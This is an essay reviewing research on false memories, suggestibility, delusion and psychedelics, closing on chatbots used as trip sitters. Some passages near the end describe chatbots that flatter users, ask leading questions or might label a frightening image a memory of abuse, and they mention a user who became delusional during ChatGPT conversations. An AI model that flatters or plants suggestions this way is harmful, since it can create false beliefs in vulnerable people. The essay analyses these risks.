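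Two coders read each account, and a third settled disagreements. An account counted as a "full" memory if the person substantially remembered the event, and as a "partial" memory if it showed some element of remembering, however minor. Speculation alone was not enough. One person whose account counted as partial recalled only that an elderly lady was very nice and that it was a relief to see her mother again.

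By this standard, 15% of participants had a false memory when they filled in the booklet, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second (8% full memories and 27% partial). Murphy and colleagues suggest that repeated questions and imagining caused the rise. That is plausible, but recall of the true events also rose, from 75% to 87%, so the increase alone does not show that people were inventing things.

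The participants' own answers were quite different. Just before the interviewer revealed the deception, only 14% said they remembered being lost, while another 52% said they believed it had happened but did not remember it. Of the 105 people with no memory of the event at the booklet stage, nine said at the end that they remembered it, and this less prominent figure may be more useful for judging what the interviews achieved.

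Most of these memories were also weak. When participants learned that one of the four stories was invented, 85% correctly picked the mall story, although some may have identified it by elimination because the true stories were often family favourites. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) followed up with the same people in *Unringing the bell* and found that being told the truth had undone the false memories for the great majority.

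Murphy and colleagues also asked 1,006 members of the public to read extracts from the second interviews as if they were jurors. When the participant had claimed to remember being lost, 70% of these readers thought the event had happened, compared with 58% when the participant had neither remembered the event nor believed it had happened. This small difference suggests that readers were mostly responding to how ordinary it is for a child to get lost in a shop. The readers had no reason to suspect a false memory and heard no cross-examination, so the result is weak evidence of how a real jury would treat an accusation of abuse.

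### The dispute over scoring

Lawyers have used the mall study to cast doubt on accusers' memories, including in the defence of the film producer Harvey Weinstein, so the rate's reliability matters. Murphy and colleagues published their transcripts, and Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the 43 accounts that the coders had judged to be false memories in *Lost in the Mall?* (2024). They looked for six details of the invented story: being lost, crying, the elderly woman's help, the reunion with the family, the place and the time (Royal Holloway, *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory*, 2025).

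On average, people explicitly recalled about one and a half of the six details, and 30% recalled none. Being lost was missing from 20% of the full memories and 58% of the partial ones. Half of the 43 people also described an experience that may have been real, such as getting lost in a different shop.

Critics usually summarise the reanalysis as finding a false memory rate of 4%, or about five people out of 123. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, explain that Andrews and Brewin reached this figure by removing people who might have been describing a real experience, setting a minimum number of recalled details, and taking account of whether participants themselves said they remembered the event. The same interviews can therefore produce very different rates, depending on what counts as a false memory.

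| What counts | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| The participant claims to remember the event or believe it happened | 66% |
| Coders find at least some element of memory | 35% |
| The participant claims to remember the event | 14% |
| Coders find that the participant substantially remembers the event | 8% |
| The account survives Andrews and Brewin's exclusions | 4% |

Andrews and Brewin count something as a false memory only if it is recognisably a memory of the suggested event and no real experience could explain it. Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues reject that standard in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). Their group includes Loftus, who ran the original study. They argue that people reconstruct all memories from fragments, general knowledge and guesswork, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones. They add that even a low rate of false memories can matter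 in practice.

Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to the list of details. According to Drouin and colleagues, Murphy and Greene point out that none of the people with full memories mentioned being five years old, but people rarely volunteer their age when describing their childhood. Counting details also gives a person's age the same weight as the fact of being lost. In Murphy and Greene's view, there is no absolute false memory rate.

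Wade and colleagues are right that a memory can still count if a detail is missing, since true memories have gaps too. Their argument is weaker for the partial memories that left out being lost. Someone who remembers a kind old lady in a shop may not remember the event that the researchers invented.

Some participants may also have been remembering real experiences, which is harder to rule out than Murphy and colleagues suggest. They turned away 63 people, about a third of those who started, because a relative thought they might once have been lost in this way. With an event this common, some of the relatives who confidently said "no" were probably mistaken. Murphy and colleagues identified only three people whose memory lasted from the booklet until after the deception was revealed, and removing them lowers the rate only to 33%. But this check would miss anyone who first recalled a real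 incident in an interview. If someone moves a real episode to the wrong shop and adds an elderly rescuer, suggestion has still changed the memory, but it has added false details to a real memory rather than created a wholly false one.

Szojka and colleagues point out that agreement between coders was low in both analyses. Researchers measure it with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and they usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. Murphy and colleagues' coders reached 0.60, and Andrews and Brewin's fell as low as 0.49 for some details. Other coders applying the same rules might well have reached different totals, so neither 35% nor 4% is very reliable as a precise figure. If a false memory is defined as an experience of remembering, the 14% from participants' own reports is probably the best single estimate from this experiment, although it rests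 on one yes-or-no question and may include a few real memories.

### From the shopping mall to therapy

Therapy differs from these experiments in ways that could make false memories either more or less likely. Scoboria and colleagues stress that their participants were students under brief and fairly mild pressure. People in therapy are often distressed and looking for an explanation, and they may see the therapist for months. In Holly Ramona's case, a psychiatrist, a sedative and a group of fellow patients also reinforced the idea of abuse. In most implantation experiments that report results for each interview, false memories became more common with each interview. More sessions might therefore produce more false memories, but no experiment has run long enough to show whether the rise continues or levels off.

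Szojka and colleagues think the danger is smaller than laboratory experiments suggest. Participants receive a complete story, apparently from a relative who was there, alongside other stories they know to be true, and they lose nothing by accepting it. A therapist who suspects forgotten abuse usually has no such witness, the relatives may deny it, and a patient who accepts the idea may lose her family.

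Abuse is also much less plausible to most people than getting lost. Kathy Pezdek and Danelle Hodge suggested to children aged five to twelve that they had once gotten lost in a mall and had once been given an enema. Most remembered neither event, but the rest were far more likely to remember getting lost than the enema. In an earlier experiment with adults, nobody came to remember an enema, though a sibling rather than a trained researcher interviewed the participants.

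However, plausibility can change. Scoboria and colleagues cite research in which a sizeable minority of American students found it plausible that they had suffered abuse they could not remember. A therapist can make the idea more plausible by quoting percentages, as Holly Ramona's counsellor did. This alone may not create a memory. Brewin and Andrews describe experiments in which people who learned that enemas had been common in their childhood became more willing to believe they had received one, but did not start to remember it. Asking a patient to picture the event would add imagery, which a statistic does not provide.

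Szojka and colleagues also note that many abused children are reluctant to tell anyone, and that only 17% of 500 reported cases in the United States reached court. Both facts are reasons to doubt that false memories often lead to convictions. They are weaker evidence about whether an adult in therapy can form a false memory, which could lead a patient to cut off her father without any court case.

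Researchers cannot ethically try to plant memories of abuse, so no experiment will measure how often therapy creates false ones. Existing experiments make it credible that suggestion produced some of the false memories described in the lawsuits. Based on these experiments, the likely contributors are repeated questioning, imagining the event and the use of personal details. False beliefs without memories also seem to be more common than false memories. In experiments with invented childhood food experiences, people who believed the event had happened changed what they intended to eat, whether or not they remembered it.

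These percentages describe people whom researchers deliberately misled. Most people who report abuse have not been through anything similar, so the percentages don't measure the share of abuse allegations that are false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 adults who report childhood abuse had a therapist who pressed them to search for hidden memories. If 35% of those 20 formed a false memory, that would be seven people, or less than 1% of the reports.

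## What suggestibility is and who is more suggestible

People can respond very differently to the same suggestion. In the Irish mall study, all the participants read a similar invented story and answered similar questions, but only a minority came to remember getting lost. "Suggestibility" covers several abilities, and someone who scores high on one test may score low on another, so a single short test might not identify the chatbot users who most need protection.

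### How researchers measure it

Hypnotic suggestibility scales measure how people respond to direct suggestions, which are open statements about what they will feel or do. The tester guides the person into a relaxed, focused state, then makes a series of suggestions, such as that the person's arm is too stiff to bend, and records how many take effect. According to *Hypnosis as a Mechanism of Emotion Regulation and Self-Integration* (2026), about 10–15% of people are highly responsive, another 10–15% respond very little, and most fall in between. Reshetnikov and Terhune (2022) found in *Taxometric evidence for a dimensional latent structure of hypnotic suggestibility* that these differences form a continuum, so highly hypnotisable people are not a separate type.

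The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale was designed with police interviews in mind and uses questions to make suggestions. *FASD and Intellectual Disability Equivalence* (Gilbert, Azumara and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The tester reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of which are misleading. For example, the tester might ask what colour a dog was when the story had no dog. The Yield score is the number of misleading questions the person goes along with. The tester then tells the person that they have made several errors, however they answered, and asks all the questions again. The Shift score is the number of answers that change. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) reports that Yield and Shift emerged as separate factors among 560 students, so a person can resist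 leading questions and still back down when told they are wrong.

A high Yield score does not necessarily mean that a person's memory has changed, because some people go along with a question to be polite or to avoid trouble. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* (2024) tested this in 454 children aged 10 to 15. Compliance, the tendency to do what others want, had a correlation of .50 with Yield (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but only .12 with delayed suggestibility, which tests whether the misleading details turn up in what a child remembers later.

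Researchers measure placebo response by giving people an inactive treatment, such as a sugar pill, and telling them what it will do. People have a nocebo response if they are warned that the treatment causes pain or nausea and then feel it.

Researchers can also count how many false details a person accepts in a misinformation experiment. In *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, Devitt and Foster (2025) showed people a silent film of an electrician stealing from a client's home, then a written account that changed four details. When participants later chose between the two versions, they picked the wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for details they had not been misled about.

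### How weakly the measures correlate

*Revisiting the domain of suggestion* (Stein, Faerman and colleagues, 2025) pooled 55 correlations between suggestibility scales from 18 studies. A separate meta-analysis, *Trait responsiveness to verbal suggestions predicts nocebo responding* (Stein, Heller and colleagues, 2024), examined whether suggestible people have stronger nocebo responses. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* (Ost, Blank and colleagues, 2013) compared two kinds of memory error in the same 120 people, the misinformation effect and false memories in a word-list task. In that task, people who study words such as "bed" and "tired" often wrongly remember seeing "sleep".

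| Measures compared | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of the Gudjonsson scale | .86 | Stein and colleagues, 2025 |
| Two direct scales, usually one with hypnosis and one without | .62 | Stein and colleagues, 2025 |
| A suggestibility scale and nocebo response | .21 | Stein and colleagues, 2024 |
| A direct scale and the Gudjonsson scale | .07 | Stein and colleagues, 2025 |
| Misinformation errors and word-list errors | −.01 | Ost and colleagues |

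People who respond to direct suggestions under hypnosis also tend to respond to them without it. But their responses predict almost nothing about how they would handle misleading questions, although few studies have compared the two. The correlation between suggestibility and nocebo responses is modest, even in the more careful studies, where it rises to .39. *The Prefrontal Cortex and Suggestion* reports no correlation between hypnotic suggestibility and placebo responses, and suggests that a person's expectations of the treatment matter more.

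Some of the low correlations may reflect poor measurement. Devitt and Foster's film task had only four misleading details, too few to estimate its reliability, and an unreliable measure cannot correlate strongly with anything. Poor measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ost and colleagues checked the reliability of their measures and still found no relationship.

The evidence is mixed on whether a suggestibility score predicts whose memory will change, which is the important question for screening. The 2025 meta-analysis by Stein and colleagues cites research in which interrogative suggestibility, the kind that the Gudjonsson scale measures, predicted false confessions and false memories. But in *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, by Battista, Lanciano and colleagues (2026), Gudjonsson scores did not predict whose memory the misinformation distorted.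 The researchers showed 184 students a video in which a professor accidentally touches a student's hand or shoulder. The next day, they told some of the students that the professor was under investigation for sexual harassment. These students made more memory errors and judged the professor more harshly.

A screening test based on one scale would therefore miss most of the people whom another scale identifies. If a company flagged the tenth of its users most responsive to direct suggestions, it would catch about 12% of the tenth most vulnerable to misleading questions, assuming a correlation of .07 and normally distributed scores. Flagging a tenth of users at random would catch 10%. Any cut-off would also be arbitrary if hypnotic suggestibility is a continuum.

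None of these studies tested whether a score predicts how someone responds to a chatbot. Participants responded to interviewers, recordings, placebos or written accounts. By analogy, Yield looks more relevant than Shift to a sycophantic chatbot, which may ask leading questions but rarely tells users that they are wrong. This is a guess about which scale to try first, and it doesn't justify using either scale to decide who may use a product.

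### Groups at greater risk

Researchers know more about which groups are suggestible on average than about which individuals are. The evidence is strongest for people with intellectual disability. Gilbert and colleagues pooled 14 studies that used the Gudjonsson scale and found that this group's total scores averaged 1.16 standard deviations higher than those of comparison groups. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with an intellectual disability is more suggestible than about 88% of the comparison group. The difference was larger for Yield (1.11) than for Shift (0.70). In individual studies, the difference in total scores ranged from none to more than two standard deviations.

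An IQ test would miss some people with this vulnerability. People with fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, a set of conditions caused by exposure to alcohol before birth, scored at least as high (1.33), though most have IQs above the usual range for intellectual disability. That figure comes from only two small studies, so it could be far from the true value.

Children are also more suggestible than adults on average. *The younger, the more susceptible to suggestion*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 1,938 participants, found that suggestibility declines gradually with age. *Meta-analytic review of the effects of suggestion on children’s memory* (Villarquide, Cea and colleagues, 2025) covered only children under 12 and estimated a 31% chance that a child would accept any given suggested detail. Suggestion had a smaller effect on children who had taken part in the event (1.31 standard deviations)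 than on those who had been less directly involved (2.00).

Adults lose their advantage over children when a false detail fits closely with what they saw. In *Eliminating age differences in children's and adults' suggestibility and memory conformity effects*, people saw pictures of closely related things, and adults were as easy to mislead as children. *Who is the better eyewitness* attributes such results to how quickly adults make associations. An adult who has seen desks, chalk and exercise books may easily accept the suggestion that there was also a blackboard. For the same reason, a plausible false detail about an adult's own past could mislead them more easily than an odd one.

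Suggestibility appears to rise again in old age. *A meta-analysis of false memory in healthy and pathological cognitive aging* (Huan, Otgaar and colleagues, 2026) found that older adults were 0.46 standard deviations more prone than younger adults to false memories caused by suggestion. Its estimate was too imprecise to show a difference between healthy older people and those with Alzheimer's disease or milder cognitive impairment. But Devitt and Foster found no age difference in misinformation errors, possibly because older people who volunteer for online studies tend to have unusually good memories.

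Lack of sleep can temporarily make anyone more suggestible. In 2016 Steven Frenda and colleagues repeatedly warned students not to press the Escape key during computer tasks. On a later night, some of the students slept in the laboratory and others stayed awake. The researchers then asked everyone to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key. Half of the sleep-deprived students signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept. Signing shows compliance and not necessarily belief, but Leo and colleagues also list sleep deprivation among the causes of false memories. Psychedelic drugs may temporarily raise suggestibility too. A test taken when someone was rested and sober would miss these changes, and users are likely to be short of sleep during long late-night conversations.

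The findings are less consistent for people prone to dissociation (feeling detached from oneself) and for people with a rich fantasy life. Stein and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which patients with dissociative disorders respond strongly to direct suggestions but have ordinary scores on the Gudjonsson scale. In the general population, Acunzo, Terhune and colleagues found that suggestibility goes along with dissociation and with absorption, the tendency to get immersed in an experience (*Absorption and dissociation mediate the relationship between direct verbal suggestibility and impulsivity/compulsivity*). Ira Hyman, who ran the spilled punch bowl experiment, also found that students who scored higher on dissociation and vivid imagination were more likely to form false childhood memories; people who easily picture a suggested scene have more imagery to mistake for a memory.

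### Reasoning biases linked to delusions

People with psychosis show the reverse of the dissociative pattern. A 2025 review by Stein and colleagues found that this group was more vulnerable than usual to misleading questions but responded normally to direct suggestions. Suggestibility alone explains delusions poorly, though, because people often hold delusions that nobody suggested and everyone around them disputes.

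Many delusions seem to begin as an attempt to explain strange experiences. In early psychosis, ordinary things such as a passing car or a phrase on the radio can feel intensely significant, and the person doesn't know why. The psychiatrist Shitij Kapur proposed in 2003 that the cause is disordered release of dopamine, a brain chemical that helps mark events as important. On this account, the feeling is real and unsettling, so the person looks for an explanation. Believing that a secret organisation is sending messages explains the car, the phrase and the unease together, and can bring relief. Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine, which fits the theory but doesn't show that delusions start as explanations.

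How quickly a person settles on an explanation also matters. Psychologists study this with the beads task. One jar holds 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, and another holds the opposite mixture. The researcher hides both jars and draws beads from one until the participant is ready to say which jar they came from. Researchers usually count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions. Robert Dudley and colleagues pooled the research in 2016 and found that people with psychosis ask for fewer beads than either healthy people or people with other mental health problems.

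Deciding quickly is sometimes sensible. If both jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the mostly red jar 85% likely, and two make it 97% likely. Stopping there is reasonable when a mistake has no consequences. In a harder version, with 60 beads of one colour and 40 of the other, two red beads make the mostly red jar only 69% likely, so stopping early is much riskier. General cognitive ability also affects the results. A large European study by Giada Tripoli and colleagues (2021) found that lower IQ accounted for much of the difference in results between people in a first episode of psychosis and healthy people. The beads task is therefore a poor way to predict who will become delusional.

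The bias against disconfirming evidence is a tendency to hold on to a view despite evidence against it. In the usual test, participants rate several explanations of a situation as they get more information. They might first read that a man is running out of a shop, which makes theft seem likely, then that he is waving, and finally that a bus is about to leave. Most people drop the theft explanation by the end. People with delusions tend to lower its rating less, even though the story is unrelated to their own beliefs. A 2017 meta-analysis by Benjamin McLean and colleagues found that this bias, like jumping to conclusions, was stronger in people with schizophrenia who were currently delusional than in those who were not. The bias could help keep a delusion going, but these comparisons cannot show whether it came first.

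### Being easily led and being hard to correct

Someone who accepts a false idea easily may also give it up easily. Most people who formed false memories in the Irish mall study gave them up once they learned the truth. A person with a delusion, by contrast, may have developed it without any outside suggestion, and may treat each correction as further proof of a plot.

These two vulnerabilities call for different protection. Ruth, the woman in the invented case, was unsure about her childhood until a chatbot proposed an explanation. Neutral questions or a plain statement that feeling uneasy isn't evidence of abuse might have protected her. Neutral questions would do less for a man who tells a chatbot that his neighbours are signalling to him through their curtains, because he supplied the idea himself. Once he is certain of it, facts may have little effect. The chatbot is more likely to help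 him if it avoids confirming the idea while he still has doubts, reminds him of ordinary explanations, and encourages him to see someone who can assess him.

Some people are both more likely to accept what a misleading question suggests and less likely to accept contrary evidence. If psychosis affects a person in both ways, he may take up every new detail that fits his belief and reject the ones that don't. For example, if he believes his neighbours are plotting against him, a chatbot that asks which neighbour is in charge could add to his delusion, and a later correction might not undo this.

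## Suggestion, memory and conviction under psychedelics

Like lack of sleep, psychedelic drugs may temporarily make people more suggestible. The classic psychedelics, which include LSD and psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms), alter perception, mood and the sense of self, mainly by stimulating one type of serotonin receptor in the brain. Besides increasing suggestibility, they may distort memory and make ideas feel true. A person can have any of these three effects without the others. For example, someone may vividly imagine a suggested scene while knowing that it isn't real, or feel certain of a revelation that nobody suggested.

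### Response to suggestion

Therapists who gave patients LSD in the 1950s noticed that it seemed to make them more suggestible. A team led by Robin Carhart-Harris later ran the first modern placebo-controlled test, published in print in 2015. The Beckley Foundation's *LSD enhances suggestibility* (2018) summarises the experiment, in which ten volunteers received an injection of salt water on one day and of 40 to 80 micrograms of LSD on another. Around two hours later, a researcher described scenes for them to imagine, such as an outstretched arm growing heavier, and they rated how real each scene felt. This test, the Creative Imagination Scale, measures response to direct suggestions, which the team called "primary suggestibility". Fradera's *LSD boosts people's suggestibility, raising possibility of clinical uses* (2014) reports that the average rating was nearly one point higher on LSD,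 on a five-point scale.

In a second test, the volunteers closed their eyes and imagined a series of brief sensations, such as the taste of honey. LSD did not significantly raise these ratings. The team concluded that LSD strengthens only fairly long and detailed suggestions, but a test of only ten people could easily have missed a moderate effect.

All ten volunteers had used psychedelics before, nine were men, and everyone received the placebo first. Fradera explains that this order kept the effects of LSD from carrying over into the placebo session. But it also meant that practice could have raised the second set of ratings, and people who recognised the drug may have expected vivid images. In *LSD, madness and healing*, Wießner, Falchi and colleagues (2021) controlled for practice by randomising the order for 24 volunteers. Ratings on the same scale also rose in that study, on a low dose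 of 50 micrograms. Expectation could still have affected the ratings, because it is hard to hide from people that they have taken LSD.

Neither experiment tested whether people on LSD accept misleading questions. This matters because scores on direct suggestion scales barely predict how sober people handle such questions. People can also respond to a direct suggestion without believing it. Carhart-Harris told New Scientist, in *LSD's Ability To Make Minds Malleable Revisited*, about a volunteer who imagined holding heavy dictionaries. The volunteer knew this was only a suggestion, but their arm ached until they let it drop a little.

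*LSD-induced increases in social adaptation to opinions similar to one's own* (Duerler, Schilbach and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 24 volunteers rated the aesthetic quality of pictures, saw a group's ratings, and then rated the pictures again. On 100 micrograms of LSD, people moved further towards the group's ratings than they did on placebo, but only when the group's opinion was already close to their own. By analogy, a companion who agrees with most of what someone says and adds a little each time might influence that person more than one who contradicts them. However, ratings of pictures can't be false, so they are a poor substitute for beliefs about one's own life.

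A 2022 review, *A neurobiological perspective on social influence*, mentions only these three experiments on psychedelics and suggestibility, although Wießner and colleagues also cite research from the 1960s. All the volunteers in the three experiments were healthy, so the results may not apply to people with depression or psychosis.

How suggestible people are before they take the drug may also matter. *Assessing expectancy and suggestibility in a trial of escitalopram v. psilocybin* (Szigeti, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 55 patients with depression. One group received two 25-milligram doses of psilocybin. The other took escitalopram, a common antidepressant, daily, plus two psilocybin doses too small to have much effect. Both groups had psychological support. Before treatment, the patients filled in a suggestibility questionnaire and said how much improvement they expected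 from each drug. On average they expected 54% improvement from psilocybin and 28% from escitalopram.

In the psilocybin group, more suggestible patients improved more on all six measures of mood and wellbeing. Scores on one widely used depression scale fell by about 3.5 more points for each additional standard deviation of suggestibility. Suggestibility did not predict improvement on escitalopram. Patients' expectations predicted improvement on escitalopram but not on psilocybin, though the trial was too small to rule out a clinically important effect of expectations on psilocybin's results. According to *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* (Chmiel and Rybakowski, 2026), adjusting for expectations also removed psilocybin's advantage over escitalopram.

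One possible explanation is that suggestible patients responded more to the therapists and the setting, and that psilocybin amplified this. They may also have had more powerful drug experiences. The trial did not measure whether anyone came to believe something false, so it does not show that suggestible patients are more likely to form false beliefs on psilocybin. But if suggestibility helps people benefit from this treatment, excluding suggestible patients would deny it to some of those it would help most.

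### Memory

Early LSD therapists reported that patients relived their childhoods with extraordinary realism. Some patients also reported reliving their births and even past lives, so a vivid sense of remembering under LSD is not good evidence that something happened. Kangaslampi and Lietz (2025), in *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory*, found no evidence that psychedelics make people's memories of their own lives more accurate or let them recall things they otherwise could not. In one small study, psilocybin made happy memories more vivid and emotional. The added vividness could itself lead to source-monitoring errors, such as mistaking an imagined event for a real one.

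Psychedelics also impair the learning of new material, more so at higher doses. Manoj Doss and colleagues studied memories formed under psilocybin and 2C-B, a synthetic psychedelic. Memory researchers distinguish recollection, which is recalling details of an earlier encounter, from familiarity, which is the feeling of having encountered something before without those details. The drugs seem to weaken recollection but leave familiarity intact or even strengthen it. People may then find something familiar because it resembles what they saw on the drug, and wrongly conclude that they saw it too. For example, someone who looked at a photograph of a beach during the session might later "recognise" a photograph of a different beach.

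MDMA (ecstasy) is not a classic psychedelic but has some similar effects. In 2022 Lilian Kloft and colleagues gave MDMA or a placebo to 60 volunteers. On a word-list test, those on MDMA more often falsely recognised words related to the ones they had studied. In two misinformation tests based on events in virtual reality, MDMA did not make the volunteers more vulnerable to outside suggestion. The drug can cause memory errors without making people easier to mislead, at least in tasks like these.

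None of these experiments tried to implant a childhood memory, and no experiment has shown that a psychedelic makes this easier. Kangaslampi and Lietz propose testing recall of real life without inventing a trauma. People would keep a diary of true, altered and invented events for several weeks. Researchers would later give them a psychedelic or a placebo and test their memory of the entries. This would show whether the drug improves accuracy or only confidence.

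### The feeling of revealed truth

Many people come out of a psychedelic experience convinced that they have learned something profound. Psychologists call this feeling of revealed truth the noetic quality. It can accompany a useful insight, such as recognising that one's anger comes from grief, or an idea that is false or too vague to check.

On LSD, the volunteers in Wießner and colleagues' experiment scored higher on a questionnaire about aberrant salience, the experience of finding ordinary things intensely significant. They also reported a stronger feeling that they were about to understand something important. These experiences resemble early psychosis, but a person on LSD usually knows that they have taken a drug, and the feeling normally fades as the drug wears off. Volunteers whose aberrant salience rose the most did not show a larger rise in suggestibility. With 24 people, this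 is weak evidence that the two effects are independent, but it is a reason to measure them separately.

*Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission* (Dupuis, 2021) draws on 18 months of fieldwork at Peruvian centres where foreign visitors take ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew, in rituals. Conversations before and after the rituals influenced what visitors saw and heard on the drug, and many then took these visions as proof of the local teaching about spirits. Dupuis rejects the idea that they were brainwashed, because they doubted the teaching and tried to test it for themselves. But if the test was another vision that the same conversations had helped to shape, it couldn't independently confirm the teaching. The fieldwork can't separate the effects of the drug from those of the ritual, the group and the visitors' own reasons for travelling to Peru.

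### Relaxed beliefs or stronger ones?

The most influential theory is REBUS (relaxed beliefs under psychedelics), which Carhart-Harris and the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in 2019. It assumes that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and revises its predictions when they fail. The more confidence the brain has in a prediction, the more contrary evidence it needs before revising it. According to REBUS, psychedelics lower this confidence, even in deeply held beliefs such as "I am worthless". New experiences then influence the belief more, and the person may give it up.

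A simplified calculation shows how this could also make a false suggestion more convincing. Suppose that Ruth, the woman in the invented case, thinks there is a 10% chance that her uncle harmed her. Someone then makes a suggestion that she treats as evidence three times as likely to arise if he harmed her as if he didn't. This raises her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a 25% chance. If a drug first halves the weight of her earlier belief, which in this kind of model means taking the square root of the odds, she starts at 1:3 instead. The same suggestion then raises her odds to 1:1, a 50% chance. Relaxing a belief can weaken well-founded doubt as easily as unfounded self-criticism.

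Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025), in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, tested the theory on 11 healthy people, who took 1 milligram of psilocybin and, four weeks later, 25 milligrams. The participants rated their confidence in beliefs about themselves and others. After the larger dose, average confidence in negative beliefs about themselves fell from 72% to 57% on the same day and to 50% four weeks later. Only the later fall was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that beliefs change after the drug than that they relax under it. Confidence in positive beliefs about themselves had risen slightly after four weeks. The researchers think the supportive setting probably contributed to these changes.

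A second theory, proposed by McGovern and colleagues in 2024, explains how psychedelics might produce new false beliefs. It is called FIBUS (false insights and beliefs under psychedelics). Once existing beliefs have relaxed, people make unusual connections between ideas and have more frequent and intense moments of sudden insight. People normally treat an "aha" feeling as a sign that an idea is right. On a psychedelic, the feeling may be strong even when the idea is wrong, and the belief can remain after the drug has worn off. In 2020, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues found a similar effect without drugs. They showed people factual claims in which one word was scrambled. People were more likely to judge a claim true when solving the scrambled word gave them an "aha" moment, though the puzzle had no bearing on whether the claim was true.

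Adam Safron's theory, ALBUS (altered beliefs under psychedelics), holds that psychedelics can strengthen beliefs as well as relax them. Beliefs may relax mainly when the serotonin receptor is stimulated very strongly, while more moderate stimulation may strengthen some of them. Strengthened beliefs could explain why people on psychedelics see faces in random patterns and why some become paranoid.

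The theories overlap, since FIBUS includes relaxation of beliefs as a first step and ALBUS allows for it at high doses. An experiment could still distinguish them by giving people different doses and tracking their confidence in particular statements before, during and after the session. Researchers would need to include some checkable statements and present evidence for and against them. REBUS predicts that confidence will fall during the session and that people will respond more to evidence in either direction. FIBUS predicts that new beliefs will appear right after moments of insight and that people will hold them with high confidence, whether they are true or false. ALBUS predicts that people will become surer of some existing beliefs, especially at lower doses, and harder to persuade otherwise.

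The evidence doesn't settle the matter. Duerler and colleagues' finding fits poorly with a simple version of REBUS, which implies that people with relaxed opinions would also move towards groups that strongly disagreed with them. But a first impression of a picture may not be the kind of belief the theory describes. Carhart-Harris himself now stresses that the effect depends on the surroundings. In *On the meaning of "plasticity" in neuroscience and mental health research* (Carhart-Harris, Zeifman and colleagues, 2026), he and his co-authors describe greater suggestibility as one form of a general openness to change, which can improve or worsen mental health. They recommend support that does not impose particular meanings on the experience.

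### Two patients with anorexia

In 2025 Peck and colleagues published reports on two patients who seemed to recover traumatic memories during psilocybin treatment for anorexia. The title called this the "therapeutic emergence of dissociated traumatic memories". On this reading, trauma had made the memories inaccessible and psilocybin helped the patients reach them. Peck and colleagues acknowledged that they could not confirm the events and that dissociative amnesia is controversial, but they tentatively suggested that psychedelics might help treat it.

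Five researchers, including Henry Otgaar, who had helped to analyse the Italian therapy tapes, replied in *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* (Kangaslampi, Wolff and colleagues, 2025). They objected that the reports had not ruled out false memories, though they did not claim that the memories were false. The reports also had not ruled out ordinary explanations for recovering true memories, such as normal forgetting, deliberate avoidance or a new understanding of an event the patient had always remembered. People also sometimes believe they have just recovered a memory that they had talked about years before, and even a memory of a real event could be partly wrong.

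The two sides also disagree about what the drug does to the brain. Peck and colleagues cited evidence that psychedelics reduce communication within a network of brain regions that is active when people think about themselves. Kangaslampi and colleagues reply that this should make memories harder to retrieve, and they cite a study in which psilocin, which the body makes from psilocybin, impaired rats' recall of something they had learned. Studies of rats and brain networks can't show whether two particular patients remembered real events, though a medical record, an old diary or a witness might. Without such evidence, the critics are right that the title claimed too much.

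Both sides agree that when a patient reports such a memory, the therapist should neither confirm nor deny it without outside evidence. Confirming it could turn a doubtful image into a firm belief, as the reassurance after Holly Ramona's amytal interview seems to have done. Open scepticism could damage the patient's trust and hurt someone who was really abused. A neutral therapist can still take the distress seriously and ask what the experience meant to the patient.

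Researchers disagree about what to tell patients before they take a psychedelic. Peck and colleagues think it may be ethically necessary to mention that forgotten or unfamiliar events from the past could come up, though they want therapists to avoid creating an expectation that this will happen. Kangaslampi and colleagues would instead explain that psychedelics often produce a feeling of revealed truth, and that this feeling is not evidence of truth. They would also have patient and therapist agree in advance that nobody will confirm or deny apparent memories in later sessions, so that patients can decide for themselves how sure to be.

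The critics' advice looks safer, because telling a patient that forgotten events may emerge is itself a suggestion, made just before the patient takes a drug that may strengthen its effect. The critics' warning also carries some risk, since it could lead a patient to doubt an accurate memory. It would make sense to give the warning while the patient is sober and can take it in more easily. No experiment has compared the two approaches.

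### Chatbots as trip sitters

A trip sitter is a sober person who looks after someone taking a psychedelic. Some people now use chatbots in this role, as Webb Wright reported in MIT Technology Review in July 2025. Peter, a Canadian student, took about eight grams of magic mushrooms alone in his bedroom in 2023. When he began to panic, he told ChatGPT he had taken too much. It replied that the effects would pass and suggested that he breathe deeply, move to another room and listen to a playlist it had made for him earlier. A human sitter could have given the same sensible advice.

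Almost all the evidence comes from journalism of this kind. It shows that people use chatbots this way, but not how many do or how often it helps or harms them. People who have had a striking experience are more likely to tell a reporter about it. No controlled study appears to have tested what happens when people talk to a chatbot while on a psychedelic. News reports about Eugene Torres, who became delusional during long conversations with ChatGPT, mention ketamine, but ketamine is an anaesthetic that works differently from the classic psychedelics.

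The concern that a chatbot could implant false memories in someone on psychedelics is based on analogy. If a user on psilocybin describes a frightening image and the chatbot calls it a memory of abuse, the drug might make that suggestion more vivid and make it feel certain. The user might be especially receptive if the chatbot had agreed with everything else they said. A chatbot also can't see that someone is confused or in physical danger, and it may not know about the drug unless the user mentions it. But it leaves a written record, so a user can check the next day whether the idea of abuse first came from them or from the chatbot, which patients in the unrecorded therapy of the 1980s and 1990s could not do.

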